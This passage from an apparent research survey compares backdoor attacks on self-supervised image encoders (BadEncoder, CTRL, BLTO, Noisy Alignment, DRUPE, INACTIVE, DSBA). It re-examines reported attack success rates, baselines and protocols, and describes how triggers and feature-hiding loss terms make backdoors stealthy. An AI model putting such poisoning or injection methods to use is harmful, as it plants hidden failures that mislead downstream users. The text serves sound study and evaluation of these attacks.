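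The missing control is the triggered accuracy of a classifier built on a clean encoder, with the same pre-training data, downstream task and trigger strength. Write $A_1$ for accuracy with the backdoored encoder and $A_0$ for accuracy with the clean one. The part of the fall that belongs to the backdoor is then

$$\big[A_1(\text{clean images}) - A_1(\text{triggered})\big] - \big[A_0(\text{clean images}) - A_0(\text{triggered})\big].$$

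The CTRL-backdoored encoder lost 35.2 points to the trigger, but the clean encoder's loss is unknown. The backdoor would account for about 30 of those points if the clean encoder lost 5, but only about 5 if it lost 30.

Saha and colleagues report all four numbers needed for this calculation. For BYOL with 1% of the labels, adding the trigger lowered the backdoored encoder's accuracy from 61.6% to 38.9%, a loss of 22.7 points, and the clean encoder's from 60.0% to 53.2%, a loss of 6.8. The backdoor therefore accounts for 15.9 points of the loss, and ordinary fragility explains about 30% of the raw fall. The share for CTRL could be quite different, because its texture covers the whole image and their trigger was a patch on one part of it.

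CTRL does report one sign of a real backdoor. When the target was a truck and the downstream task had no class named "truck", triggered images tended to be classified as buses, pickup trucks or trains. Random damage would be unlikely to favour vehicles. But damaged images can also drift towards a few classes, as images with the white square did towards the digit one on SVHN, so the test also needs the clean encoder's predictions on the same triggered images. If those are spread over other classes while the backdoored encoder's predictions are mostly vehicles, the poison is the likely cause.

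## Noisy Alignment (2025): both kinds of attack re-measured on one test bench

BadEncoder's success rates of 95% to 99.7% and the much more varied results of the poisoning attacks were measured with different encoders, datasets and classifiers, which may explain part of the gap. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used one procedure to test BadEncoder, four earlier poisoning attacks and their own new poisoning attack, Noisy Alignment. BadEncoder did far better than the four earlier poisoning attacks on ImageNet-100, but several poisoning attacks beat it on CIFAR-10. Many of the scores also differ widely from those in the original papers.

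### One procedure for six attacks

Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 300 epochs with each of MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam and SimCLR. They then froze each encoder, scaled its feature vectors to length one so that only their direction counted, and fitted a linear probe for the pre-training dataset. They took the scores at the end of training, not at the checkpoint where the attack did best.

The trigger was one of Saha and colleagues' coloured squares, 50×50 pixels on ImageNet-100 and 8×8 on CIFAR-10. The exceptions were CTRL and BLTO, which kept their own triggers. BLTO, from *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, uses a small neural network to compute a different faint change for each image.

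The attackers had about 650 poisoned images on ImageNet-100 and about 2,500 on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues call both 0.5% of the training set, but 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images is 5%. Each number is half of the target class, which may explain the error. The CIFAR-10 attackers had five times the 500 poisoned images used in the CTRL and BLTO papers.

### The head-to-head

All figures are ASRs in per cent. The CorruptEncoder row is the stronger version, CorruptEncoder+.

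| Dataset | Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Saha and colleagues' attack | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| | CTRL | 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 42.1 |
| | BLTO | 45.1 | 77.6 | 31.6 | 51.0 |
| | Noisy Alignment | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |
| | BadEncoder | 97.1 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Saha and colleagues' attack | 67.6 | 40.1 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
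| | CTRL | 11.2 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| | BLTO | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| | Noisy Alignment | 75.9 | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.6 |
| | BadEncoder | 72.2 | 81.8 | 65.1 | 77.9 |

On ImageNet-100, the best earlier poisoning attack scores 21 points below BadEncoder with BYOL and 42 to 44 points below it with the other three methods. Noisy Alignment narrows the gap and scores slightly higher than BadEncoder with SimSiam.

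On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment beats BadEncoder with three of the four learning methods, and Saha and colleagues' 2021 attack beats BadEncoder with SimSiam. The larger poison budget must help the poisoning attacks here, but BadEncoder also does much worse than in earlier tests. Its success rate with SimCLR is 77.9%, while Jia and colleagues reported 98.51% on CIFAR-10 with a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on STL-10. Chen and colleagues treat attacks that control training as an upper bound on what poisoning can do, but they don't explain why poisoning attacks exceed that bound here.

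A missing anchor term in the loss may explain the scores of 65% and 72%. Such scores are odd for BadEncoder, which usually either succeeds almost completely or fails, but Jia and colleagues got a similar one when they left out that term. The objective that Chen and colleagues give for this family of attacks also lacks it, so their re-run may have left it out. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why ImageNet-100 wasn't affected.

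The table also gives accuracy on triggered images for the poisoning attacks, and some of the weaker attacks cause more errors than their ASR reflects. With CorruptEncoder+ on SimSiam and ImageNet-100, 26.1% of triggered images are classified as the target class and 25.0% as their true class, so about 49% get some other wrong label. Only 33.9% of clean images are misclassified. The trigger therefore moves at least 15% of the test images into wrong classes other than the target, much as Saha and colleagues' Rottweiler trigger led to predictions of other dog breeds.

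Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary supervised classifier on Saha and colleagues' poisoned images. The ASR was 24.8% on ImageNet-100, lower than with any of the four self-supervised methods, and 80.9% on CIFAR-10, higher than with any of them.

### Why control over training might matter

Chen and colleagues explain the gap by what the encoder learns to ignore. If the trigger is pasted on a photo of a panda, the attack works only if the encoder reacts to the trigger and ignores the panda. BadEncoder trains the encoder directly on such images. Saha and colleagues' poisoned images show the trigger only on photos of the target class, so they don't teach the encoder to ignore the rest of the image when it shows something else, like a panda.

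To make this precise, write $u$ for the reference image's feature vector, scaled to length one, and $v$ for the triggered image's. Split $v$ into a part along $u$ and a part $v_\perp$ at right angles to it, which holds whatever the encoder still registers about the panda:

$$v = \alpha u + v_\perp, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}.$$

An attacker can raise this cosine by making $\alpha$ larger or $v_\perp$ smaller. Chen and colleagues call the first effect alignment and the second noise compression, and hypothesise that earlier poisoning attacks achieve only alignment.

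Increasing $\alpha$ and shrinking $v_\perp$ aren't really separate goals. If $v$ also has length one, then $\alpha^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2 = 1$, so any increase in $\alpha$ shrinks $v_\perp$. The useful part of the explanation is that Noisy Alignment's poisoned images combine a picture of something else that contains the trigger with a photo of the target class, so random cropping sometimes makes the encoder match the two.

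To test the idea, Chen and colleagues built a variant that inserts such pairs directly into the training batches. It scored 96.1% to 98.5% on ImageNet-100, about the same as BadEncoder. This supports the explanation, but the variant also gives the encoder a correct pair every time, while a poisoning attacker depends on random cropping to produce one. The variant's advantage could come from the number of correct pairs as much as from their content.

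CorruptEncoder also puts the trigger on an unrelated background, so it should do better than Saha and colleagues' attack. On ImageNet-100, it does better with MoCo v2 and SimCLR, but it is 25 points behind with SimSiam and 50 behind with BYOL.

### Moving to another downstream dataset

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues still pre-trained on ImageNet-100 but took the attacker's reference images from a different dataset, apparently the same one on which they measured the attack's success. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the ASR of Noisy Alignment.

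| Reference and downstream data | MoCo v2 | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 (the main experiment) | 68.3%, 84.8% | 66.5%, 97.1% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 61.1%, 77.1% | 54.7%, 84.3% |
| STL-10 | 70.2%, 59.0% | 70.5%, 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.2%, 42.9% | 53.5%, 49.8% |

With SimSiam, the ASR falls from 97.1% to about half that on the two small datasets. The baseline is higher with ten classes than with a hundred, so the real fall is a little larger. Clean accuracy doesn't predict the fall, since STL-10 has the highest clean accuracy in the table. The target class and reference images presumably change with the dataset, as they did in the CorruptEncoder experiments.

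Within ImageNet-100, the choice of target seems to matter less for this attack. With SimSiam, Chen and colleagues planted backdoors for two, three or four classes at once, each with its own trigger, in six combinations. The ASR ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%, and the two lowest scores came from the two four-class combinations that included a pickup truck. Each score covers a whole combination, so the attack could still be weaker on an individual class.

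### A trigger that works on a clean encoder

According to Chen and colleagues, images with BLTO's trigger resemble the target class so strongly that 80% to 90% of them are classified as that class even with an encoder that has no backdoor. Most of BLTO's 99% on CIFAR-10, which looks like the best result in the table, would then come from the trigger alone. The triggered images would work much like adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool an ordinary classifier.

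BLTO's design makes this plausible. The attacker trains a network to produce triggers that move images towards the target class in the feature space of a stand-in encoder. When the target was a nautilus, the trigger had tentacle-like shapes. Other encoders might respond to such a pattern too, whether or not they were trained on poisoned images.

The original experiments do not settle the matter. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* reports ASRs of 10.0%, 10.4% and 10.1% on CIFAR-10 for encoders without a backdoor. A trigger with no effect would give these rates, as would no trigger at all, and the paper doesn't say which trigger, if any, it used. A later table lists an ASR of 90.88% for a clean MoCo encoder, which would agree with Chen and colleagues, but this figure and those beside it for Saha and colleagues' attack are probably copying errors, since they also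 appear in the paper's table on batch sizes.

Another table in the BLTO paper suggests that the trigger alone is not enough to fool every encoder. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 10.2% at a temperature of 0.1, 12.2% at 0.2, 26.8% at 0.5 and 81.9% at 0.8. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of 90%. None of the four ASRs matches the headline 91.3% for the same attack, so something other than the temperature must differ between the two tables.

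The baseline therefore seems to depend on the combination of trigger and encoder. Chen and colleagues' figure of 80% to 90% may be correct for their own encoders but not for BLTO's.

### Two ways to correct for the baseline

Chen and colleagues add a corrected row to their table. They say it normalises BLTO's ASR by that of the uninfected model, but they give no formula. The corrected score with MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10 is 13.1%.

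Write $a$ for the ASR with the poisoned encoder and $b$ for the baseline ASR. There are two obvious corrections:

$$\text{difference} = a - b, \qquad \text{share of the rest} = \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

If the 13.1% is a difference, the baseline was 99.1 − 13.1 = 86.0%. The same subtraction gives baselines of 90.3%, 81.4% and 83.1% for the other three learning methods, which fits the stated 80% to 90% well. The second formula would need a baseline of about 99%, which rules it out. A percentage increase over the baseline, $(a-b)/b$, would fit about as well as subtraction, with baselines of 84% to 91%. The rest of this section assumes subtraction because it is the simpler reading.

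The second column below is the corrected score that Chen and colleagues print. The last two follow from it by arithmetic.

| Dataset and method | ASR | Corrected ASR | Implied baseline | Share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 13.1% | 86.0% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 99.4% | 9.1% | 90.3% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, SimSiam | 99.1% | 17.7% | 81.4% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 98.7% | 15.6% | 83.1% | 92% |
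| ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 45.1% | 34.0% | 11.1% | 38% |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 77.6% | 47.1% | 30.5% | 68% |
| ImageNet-100, SimSiam | 31.6% | 23.1% | 8.5% | 25% |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 51.0% | 33.8% | 17.2% | 41% |

The difference measures the harm added by the poisoning, which sends about 13 more of every 100 triggered images to the target class. With a baseline of 86%, the difference cannot exceed 14 points, so even a perfect backdoor would look weak by this measure.

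The share of the rest measures how many of the images that the trigger alone fails to send to the target are sent there by the backdoor. Here the trigger alone fails on 14 images in 100, and the backdoor sends at least 13.1 of those to the target, or about 94%. This is a minimum because the poisoned encoder may no longer send all of the other 86 to the target, in which case it must send more of the 14 there. The measure becomes unstable as the baseline nears 100%, because the result then depends on a handful of images.

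The two corrections can rank attack results differently. BLTO with MoCo v2 does better on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10 when measured by the difference (34.0 points against 13.1), but much worse when measured by the share of the rest (38% against 94%). The uncorrected ASR still matters to someone using the encoder, because an image that the trigger sends to the wrong class is misclassified however the ASR is corrected.

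Only BLTO's row is corrected for the clean encoder's attack success rate (ASR). Noisy Alignment's 75.9% with MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10 is a raw score, and the clean encoder's ASR there is 8.0%. Noisy Alignment therefore adds 67.9 points, about 74% of the 92 points it could have added. This increase is much larger than BLTO's but a smaller share of the possible increase.

The correction also affects Chen and colleagues' headline claim that Noisy Alignment improves on existing poisoning attacks by 1.2 to 45.9 points on ImageNet-100. The 1.2-point gain is Noisy Alignment's lead over Saha and colleagues' attack with BYOL, 71.4% against 70.2%. BLTO's raw score in that setting is 77.6%, so Noisy Alignment comes first only if BLTO's baseline is subtracted.

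Comparing a poisoned encoder with a clean one isolates the effect of poisoning only if the two are otherwise alike. For MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, the clean encoder has 69.0% accuracy and the BLTO-poisoned encoder has 82.6%. Poisoning is unlikely to improve accuracy that much, so the encoders probably differ in some other way, and the trigger might have a different success rate on a clean encoder comparable to the BLTO one.

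### The same attack in different papers

The BLTO paper used its own protocol, which poisoned 1% of the training images and targeted one class per dataset (truck in CIFAR-10, apple in CIFAR-100 and nautilus in ImageNet-100). The encoder was a ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100, and the default random augmentations did not include blurring. The downstream task used a nearest-neighbour classifier built on the whole clean training set.

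Noisy Alignment also re-ran Saha and colleagues' attack and CTRL. With the other re-runs, this gives several scores for the same attack under nominally the same conditions.

| Attack | Setting | Its own paper | Other papers | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' attack | MoCo v2, ImageNet-100 subsets | 9.3% (1% of labels), 12.2% (10%) | 14.2% (Tejankar and colleagues), 5.5% (Zhang and colleagues) | 50.9% |
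| Saha and colleagues' attack | BYOL, ImageNet-100 subsets | 29.1% (1% of labels), 37.8% (10%) | 42.0% (Tejankar and colleagues), 7.6% (CTRL paper), 13.9% (BLTO paper) | 70.2% |
| CorruptEncoder | MoCo v2, ImageNet-100 subsets | 96.2% | none | 55.1% (CorruptEncoder+) |
| CTRL | SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 32.2% (BLTO paper) | 22.0%, or 81.1% without blur |
| CTRL | SimSiam, ImageNet-100 subsets | 39.2% | 35.6%, or 1.0% with blur (BLTO paper) | 0.1% |
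| BLTO | SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | none | 98.7% |
| BLTO | SimSiam, ImageNet-100 subsets | 98.6% | none | 31.6% |

With BYOL, the same poisoning attack scores from 7.6% to 70.2%. Comparisons between attacks also vary. With MoCo v2, Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder led Saha and colleagues' attack by 91 points, but on the 2025 test bench the stronger version of CorruptEncoder leads it by four points.

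These are the main differences between the protocols.

| | Saha and colleagues | CTRL paper | Zhang and colleagues | BLTO paper | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images, ImageNet-100 | about 650 | 1,300 | 650 | 1,300 | about 650 |
| Poisoned images, CIFAR-10 | not used | 500 | not used | 500 | about 2,500 |
| Blur in pre-training | yes, as is standard for MoCo v2 | no | yes | no, by default | yes |
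| Downstream classifier | linear probe, 1% or 10% of labels | MLP probe | linear probe, 10% of labels | nearest neighbours | linear probe, normalised features |

### What explains the differences

Blur, which wipes out CTRL's fine texture, is the only difference anyone has isolated. Chen and colleagues raised CTRL's ASR from 22.0% to 81.1% by removing blur in their SimCLR runs on CIFAR-10. In the BLTO experiments with SimSiam on ImageNet-100, adding blur lowered CTRL's ASR from 35.6% to 1.0%.

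The 81.1% is close to the 85.3% in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, but blur may not explain the whole disagreement, because the 2025 runs also had five times as many poisoned images and a different classifier. The BLTO experimenters used 500 images and no blur, as the original did, but got only 32.2%, which they attribute to the victim's training code. Their encoder was the most accurate of the three on clean images, and the 2025 encoder without blur was the least accurate, at 69.1%. The ASR was lowest for the most accurate encoder, which fits their explanation, but this is weak evidence because the three runs differ in so many ways.

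Blur can't explain BLTO's fall from 98.6% to 31.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that random variation in training weakens its faint trigger, but the BLTO experimenters had already tested this and found 99.1% with blur and 98.6% without. The remaining possible causes are the smaller encoder, half as many poisoned images, a different classifier and probably a different target class. No run changes only one of these.

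Training length partly explains the difference in CorruptEncoder's results. Chen and colleagues tracked three runs and found that the ASR reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs with MoCo v2 and BYOL, then often declined. They suspect that later training, which spreads different images apart in feature space, weakens the association between the trigger and the reference image. BYOL's final score is 20.4%, so stopping early could have tripled it. Zhang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, compared with 300 in the 2025 runs. But even the early peak is below the 96.2% they reported, and they used a different set of 100 classes, a different target and a slightly smaller trigger. The 2025 runs reused Zhang and colleagues' official reference images, and the attack depends on the new classifier labelling those correctly.

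The result for Saha and colleagues' attack is the hardest to explain. Chen and colleagues used the original triggers, number of poisoned images and training settings, except for the number of epochs, yet the ASR with MoCo v2 rose from about 9% to 50.9%. The choice of target class can't fully explain the increase, since the highest score for any of the original ten classes was 29.9%. Longer training may have helped the attack, although it seems to have hurt CorruptEncoder. Normalising the features may also have raised the ASR, but the original probe may have done something similar.

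The effect of the classifier would take the least compute to isolate, because anyone with a saved encoder could fit a linear probe, an MLP probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier to it and score all three on the same triggered images. Isolating the effect of the target class, the set of poisoned images or the training length would require new pre-training runs. The published comparisons change several of these factors at once.

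### No common benchmark yet

Chen and colleagues took their ImageNet-100 split and triggers from Saha and colleagues. *DEFUSE*, from August 2026, uses the same split for its SimSiam encoders. It covers seven attacks from both threat models, including Saha and colleagues' attack, CTRL, BLTO and BadEncoder. All of its attacks on SimSiam target the lorikeet class.

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) starts from published BadEncoder encoders, the closest this literature comes to a common test object. For CTRL, it trains new encoders for 800 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-100, with the ImageNet-100 images shrunk to 64×64 pixels to match the original. *DEFUSE* resizes the images to 224×224, so a score for "CTRL on ImageNet-100" refers to a different encoder in each paper.

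No shared benchmark for backdoors in self-supervised encoders seems to have come into general use by late 2026. Such a benchmark would use the same encoders, target classes and classifier throughout, and report the baseline for each trigger. BackdoorBench is the obvious place for one, but it is unclear whether it covers self-supervised encoders, and none of the five papers compared in the tables above takes its scores from it.

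## DRUPE, INACTIVE and DSBA (2024 to 2026): encoder injection with hidden triggers

BadEncoder's trigger, a white square, is easy to see, and the features it produces are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. DRUPE, INACTIVE and DSBA try to hide the trigger, the features or both. All three papers report attack success rates (ASRs) of 93% to 100%, mostly on BadEncoder's datasets. Their comparisons of these attacks are much less consistent. INACTIVE's ASR is about 98% to 99.8% in its own paper and 75% to 87% on the same six pairs of datasets in the DSBA paper.

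### What each attack adds

Tao, Wang and colleagues, in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, presented DRUPE in 2024. They noticed that BadEncoder's pull term squeezes triggered images into a tiny region of feature space, well away from the clean images. In one encoder, the average cosine similarity between two triggered images was 0.99, compared with 0.27 between two clean ones. DRUPE adds a penalty to prevent this,

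$$L_{\text{diff}} = \frac{d(\text{clean features},\ \text{triggered features})}{\sigma},$$

where $d$ is the sliced Wasserstein distance. It projects both sets of features onto many random directions and averages how far apart they lie along each. The divisor $\sigma$ is the spread of the clean features. Without it, the encoder could lower the penalty by shrinking all its features towards one point.

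DRUPE also spreads out the triggered images in feature space. It makes 50 cropped and recoloured variants of each reference input, pulls every triggered image towards the nearest variant, and penalises similarity between triggered images. The trigger is still a white square, so DRUPE hides the backdoor only in feature space.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces INACTIVE, which hides the trigger itself. This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who introduced CorruptEncoder. A small generator network slightly changes the colours of each image. The attacker trains it to keep the image looking like the original, to move the image's features towards those of the reference input, and to make colour changes unlike the random ones used in pre-training. The attacker alternates between training the generator and training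 the encoder, using BadEncoder's three loss terms for the encoder.

*DSBA* (March 2026) also alternates between training a generator and an encoder. Like INACTIVE's, its trigger varies from image to image. DSBA adds a limit on how much any pixel may change (typically 8 of 255 brightness levels), a loss term that matches the mean and variance of clean and triggered features, and a schedule that adjusts the weights of the loss terms during training.

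That schedule puts more weight on the attack when the current ASR is below 95%. Measuring ASR requires a downstream classifier, yet *DSBA* assumes the attacker does not know the downstream tasks. The attack also uses three to five reference inputs for each pair of downstream task and target class. The attacker therefore seems to know more in the experiments than in the threat model.

### Results on the shared datasets

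All three attacks start from ResNet-18 encoders trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 or STL-10. For a larger encoder, DRUPE and INACTIVE use a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet, and DSBA uses one trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. DRUPE and INACTIVE use BadEncoder's MLP probe. DSBA uses a two-layer MLP "predictor", which is probably the same thing.

Each cell gives clean accuracy with the clean encoder, then with the backdoored one, then the ASR, all in per cent.

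| Pre-training data | Downstream task | DRUPE | INACTIVE | DSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 76.1 → 74.4, 96.7 | 76.1 → 74.0, 99.7 | 77.4 → 76.5, 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 80.8 → 80.4, 97.2 | 81.8 → 79.2, 98.7 | 80.1 → 78.2, 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 61.5 → 76.0, 96.2 | 61.5 → 63.7, 98.8 | 65.4 → 64.7, 94.9 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.7 → 84.4, 98.4 | 86.8 → 87.1, 99.6 | 83.2 → 84.2, 99.7 |
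| STL-10 | GTSRB | 76.8 → 75.9, 96.1 | 76.1 → 75.8, 98.0 | 77.3 → 75.2, 96.4 |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 56.9 → 75.6, 96.7 | 55.4 → 58.6, 99.8 | 57.5 → 60.2, 95.7 |
| ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet | STL-10 | 94.6 → 94.3, 99.3 | 95.7 → 93.5, 100.0 | 85.5 → 84.2, 98.1 |
| ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet | GTSRB | 79.6 → 79.7, 99.5 | 80.3 → 82.8, 96.0 | 78.3 → 76.1, 96.3 |
| ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN | 73.7 → 84.1, 98.8 | 74.8 → 75.4, 100.0 | 74.7 → 72.2, 93.1 |

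ASR varies across tasks by 3.4 points for DRUPE, 4.0 for INACTIVE and 6.5 for DSBA. These spreads are small next to those in the poisoning results, but each dataset again has only one target class. INACTIVE's ASR is lowest on GTSRB with each of the three encoders.

Clean accuracy fell on some downstream datasets even though the average barely changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report an average of 72.96% with the clean encoders and 73.10% with the backdoored ones over the first six rows. GTSRB on the CIFAR-10 encoder lost 2.7 points and STL-10 lost 2.1, while SVHN gained 2.2 and 3.3.

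### The missing baseline

None of the three papers gives a baseline ASR for its main experiments. This matters little for DRUPE, because Jia and colleagues had already measured how a white square affects clean encoders on the same tasks. INACTIVE and DSBA optimise their triggers to move an image's features towards the target, so their triggers might also work on a clean encoder, as BLTO's reportedly does.

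The ablations suggest that much of the attack's success depends on the generators. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues stopped training the generator to move features towards the reference input, but still trained the encoder to do so, INACTIVE's ASR fell from 99.58% to 10.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.97% to 7.46% on GTSRB. This could be because the generator needs that training to produce a pattern the encoder can learn to detect, or because the pattern it produces with that training already carries features of the target class.

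DSBA's ablation points towards the second. Without the term that trains the encoder to link triggered images to the target, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 51.25%, about five times the rate expected from a harmless trigger. This result is confounded because the same term also protects the encoder's ordinary features, and clean accuracy fell to 60.25% without it. Testing images that carry INACTIVE's or DSBA's triggers on the untouched encoder would settle the question without any new encoder training.

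### Six self-supervised methods

INACTIVE's "five datasets" are CIFAR-10, STL-10, GTSRB, SVHN and ImageNet, which is used only for pre-training. The six learning methods are SimCLR, MoCo, SimSiam, BYOL, CLIP and SwAV, which learns by assigning variants of an image to the same cluster. The encoder in the first five rows below was trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the backdoored encoder's clean accuracy, then the ASR.

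| Method | STL-10 | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 74.0%, 99.7% | 79.2%, 98.7% | 63.7%, 98.8% |
| MoCo | 72.6%, 99.8% | 68.1%, 100.0% | 74.6%, 100.0% |
| SimSiam | 64.8%, 99.4% | 29.0%, 99.9% | 52.2%, 100.0% |
| BYOL | 79.5%, 100.0% | 70.7%, 100.0% | 42.8%, 99.7% |
| SwAV | 66.3%, 99.8% | 79.4%, 100.0% | 76.7%, 96.9% |
| CLIP | not tested | not tested | 69.0%, 100.0% |

The self-supervised training method hardly affects the ASR, but clean accuracy on GTSRB ranges from 29.0% with SimSiam to 79.4% with SwAV. The supplement to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* gives no clean-encoder accuracy for MoCo, SimSiam, BYOL or SwAV, so it is unclear whether the attack lowered SimSiam's accuracy or its encoder was already poor at traffic signs. For CLIP, which has a clean-encoder baseline, accuracy fell only from 70.6% to 69.0%.

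DRUPE looks more sensitive to the encoder. Tao and colleagues tried it on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained with a newer method called Mugs. The ASR on GTSRB was 84.0%, 13 points lower than with the ResNet-18. Both the architecture and the learning method changed, so either could be responsible for the drop.

### Triggers borrowed from supervised learning

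Researchers had already built inconspicuous triggers for ordinary classifiers. WaNet warps the image slightly, ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and other triggers apply a photo filter such as Instagram's Kelvin or Xpro2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced BadEncoder's white square with these triggers and CTRL's, and left the rest of BadEncoder's training unchanged. The figures are ASRs in per cent.

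| Pre-training data | Downstream task | WaNet | CTRL's trigger | Kelvin filter | Xpro2 filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 9.8 | 16.9 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 5.5 | 98.0 | 2.5 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 18.0 | 40.9 | 22.1 | 30.9 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 5.2 | 8.2 | 73.0 | 14.0 |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 16.8 | 3.3 | 38.0 | 18.7 |

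WaNet scored about the same as a trigger with no effect would. ISSBA did no better on Google's ImageNet encoder, scoring 10.0% on STL-10, 5.1% on GTSRB and 18.0% on SVHN, and it lowered clean accuracy on GTSRB by 14 points.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues blame the random changes used in pre-training, which the encoder learns to ignore. If a trigger is itself one of these changes, such as a shift in colour, a perfectly trained encoder gives the triggered image the same features as the original, so the trigger has no effect. They prove this and argue that real encoders also ignore small changes that resemble the ones they were trained on. As evidence, they show that a SimCLR encoder's features barely separate WaNet images from randomly altered ones.

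The theorem describes the encoder before the attack, but an injection attacker retrains it. BadEncoder's training could in principle make the encoder sensitive to the warp again, so the theorem explains why a faint trigger is a difficult starting point but does not rule out success.

The explanation fits the table's results for WaNet, but not so well for the others. If the encoder did not respond to a trigger, the trigger's ASR would stay near the baseline on every task, but CTRL's ranges from 3.3% to 98.0% and the Kelvin filter's from 1.2% to 73.0%. The very low scores are also evidence of a response. About a fifth of SVHN's test images are ones, so an ASR of 3.3% means that at most a sixth of the real ones kept their label when CTRL's faint texture was added. The trigger must have changed the features a good deal and made the classifier label the images as some other digit, much as BadEncoder's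 second truck photo led to the wrong class. Accuracy on triggered images would help check this, but the paper doesn't report it.

INACTIVE's ablation gives the explanation some support. Without the term that keeps the trigger unlike the random colour changes, the ASR fell from 99.6% to 67.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.0% to 52.3% on GTSRB. However, that term also rewards larger colour changes, which are easier for an encoder to detect whether or not they resemble the random ones.

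### How much of the protocol is the same

| | BadEncoder | DRUPE | INACTIVE | DSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main downstream tasks | GTSRB, SVHN, STL-10, CIFAR-10 | the same | the same | the same |
| Target classes | priority sign, digit one, truck, airplane | priority sign on GTSRB; probably the same elsewhere | the same | not named |
| Reference inputs | one per task by default | BadEncoder's, three in the attack | BadEncoder's | three to five, chosen automatically |
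| Shadow images (ResNet-18) | 50,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | not stated |

DRUPE and INACTIVE largely reuse the same protocol, and INACTIVE starts from the encoder weights that Jia and colleagues released. Both papers' near-perfect scores confirm that the attack works on a few target classes, with reference photos already known to suit those classes. The scores are little evidence that it would work on other classes or with untried photos.

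Tao and colleagues tested other reference inputs for DRUPE on GTSRB with the CIFAR-10 encoder. Five random selections of three images gave an average ASR of 96.3%, with a spread of 1.1 points. Three typical images of the target class gave 99.2%, and three deliberately unusual ones gave 68.2%, still far above the 0.23% from BadEncoder's worst truck photo. DRUPE sends each triggered image to its nearest reference variant, so some images can still reach a variant that the classifier labels correctly, whereas BadEncoder's single cluster tends to succeed or fail as a whole.

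The number of shadow images also affects how the attacks rank. On the same task, DRUPE's ASR was 84.6% with 2,500 shadow images, 97.2% with 10,000 and 99.1% with 15,000, while INACTIVE's was 98.7% with 50,000. INACTIVE's comparison table shows it ahead of DRUPE, but the DRUPE figures are identical to those in Tao and colleagues' paper and were evidently copied from it. The table therefore appears to compare INACTIVE with 50,000 shadow images against DRUPE with 10,000.

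### Re-running BadEncoder, and INACTIVE

Tao and colleagues re-ran BadEncoder on nine pairs of datasets and got an average ASR of 99.0%. Eight of the nine scores are within 1.3 points of those that Jia and colleagues reported. The ninth, GTSRB on the STL-10 encoder, rose from 95.0% to 99.2%. BadEncoder's ASR therefore reproduces well when the tasks, reference inputs and probe stay the same, though it reproduced less well in Chen and colleagues' different set-up on CIFAR-10.

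Clean accuracy changed more. On SVHN, the backdoored encoder was already more accurate than the clean one in the original experiments, and the gap was wider in the re-run.

| Encoder, scored on SVHN | Jia and colleagues, clean → backdoored | Tao and colleagues' re-run, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 58.5% → 69.3% | 61.5% → 77.2% |
| Trained on STL-10 | 55.4% → 65.6% | 56.9% → 76.0% |
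| Trained on ImageNet | 72.6% → 73.8% | 73.7% → 84.6% |

Tao and colleagues, like Jia and colleagues, attribute the gain to the extra training. The size of the shadow set can't explain why the gain grew, because the re-run nominally used fewer images, and in the original experiments fewer images meant a smaller gain. The two versions of BadEncoder have almost the same ASR but are different encoders.

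Zhang, Wang and colleagues report BadEncoder results only for CLIP on SVHN. The accuracy (70.27%) and ASR (99.99%) exactly match the original BadEncoder results, which suggests they were also copied. *DSBA* compares its stealth with BadEncoder's but doesn't re-measure BadEncoder's ASR.

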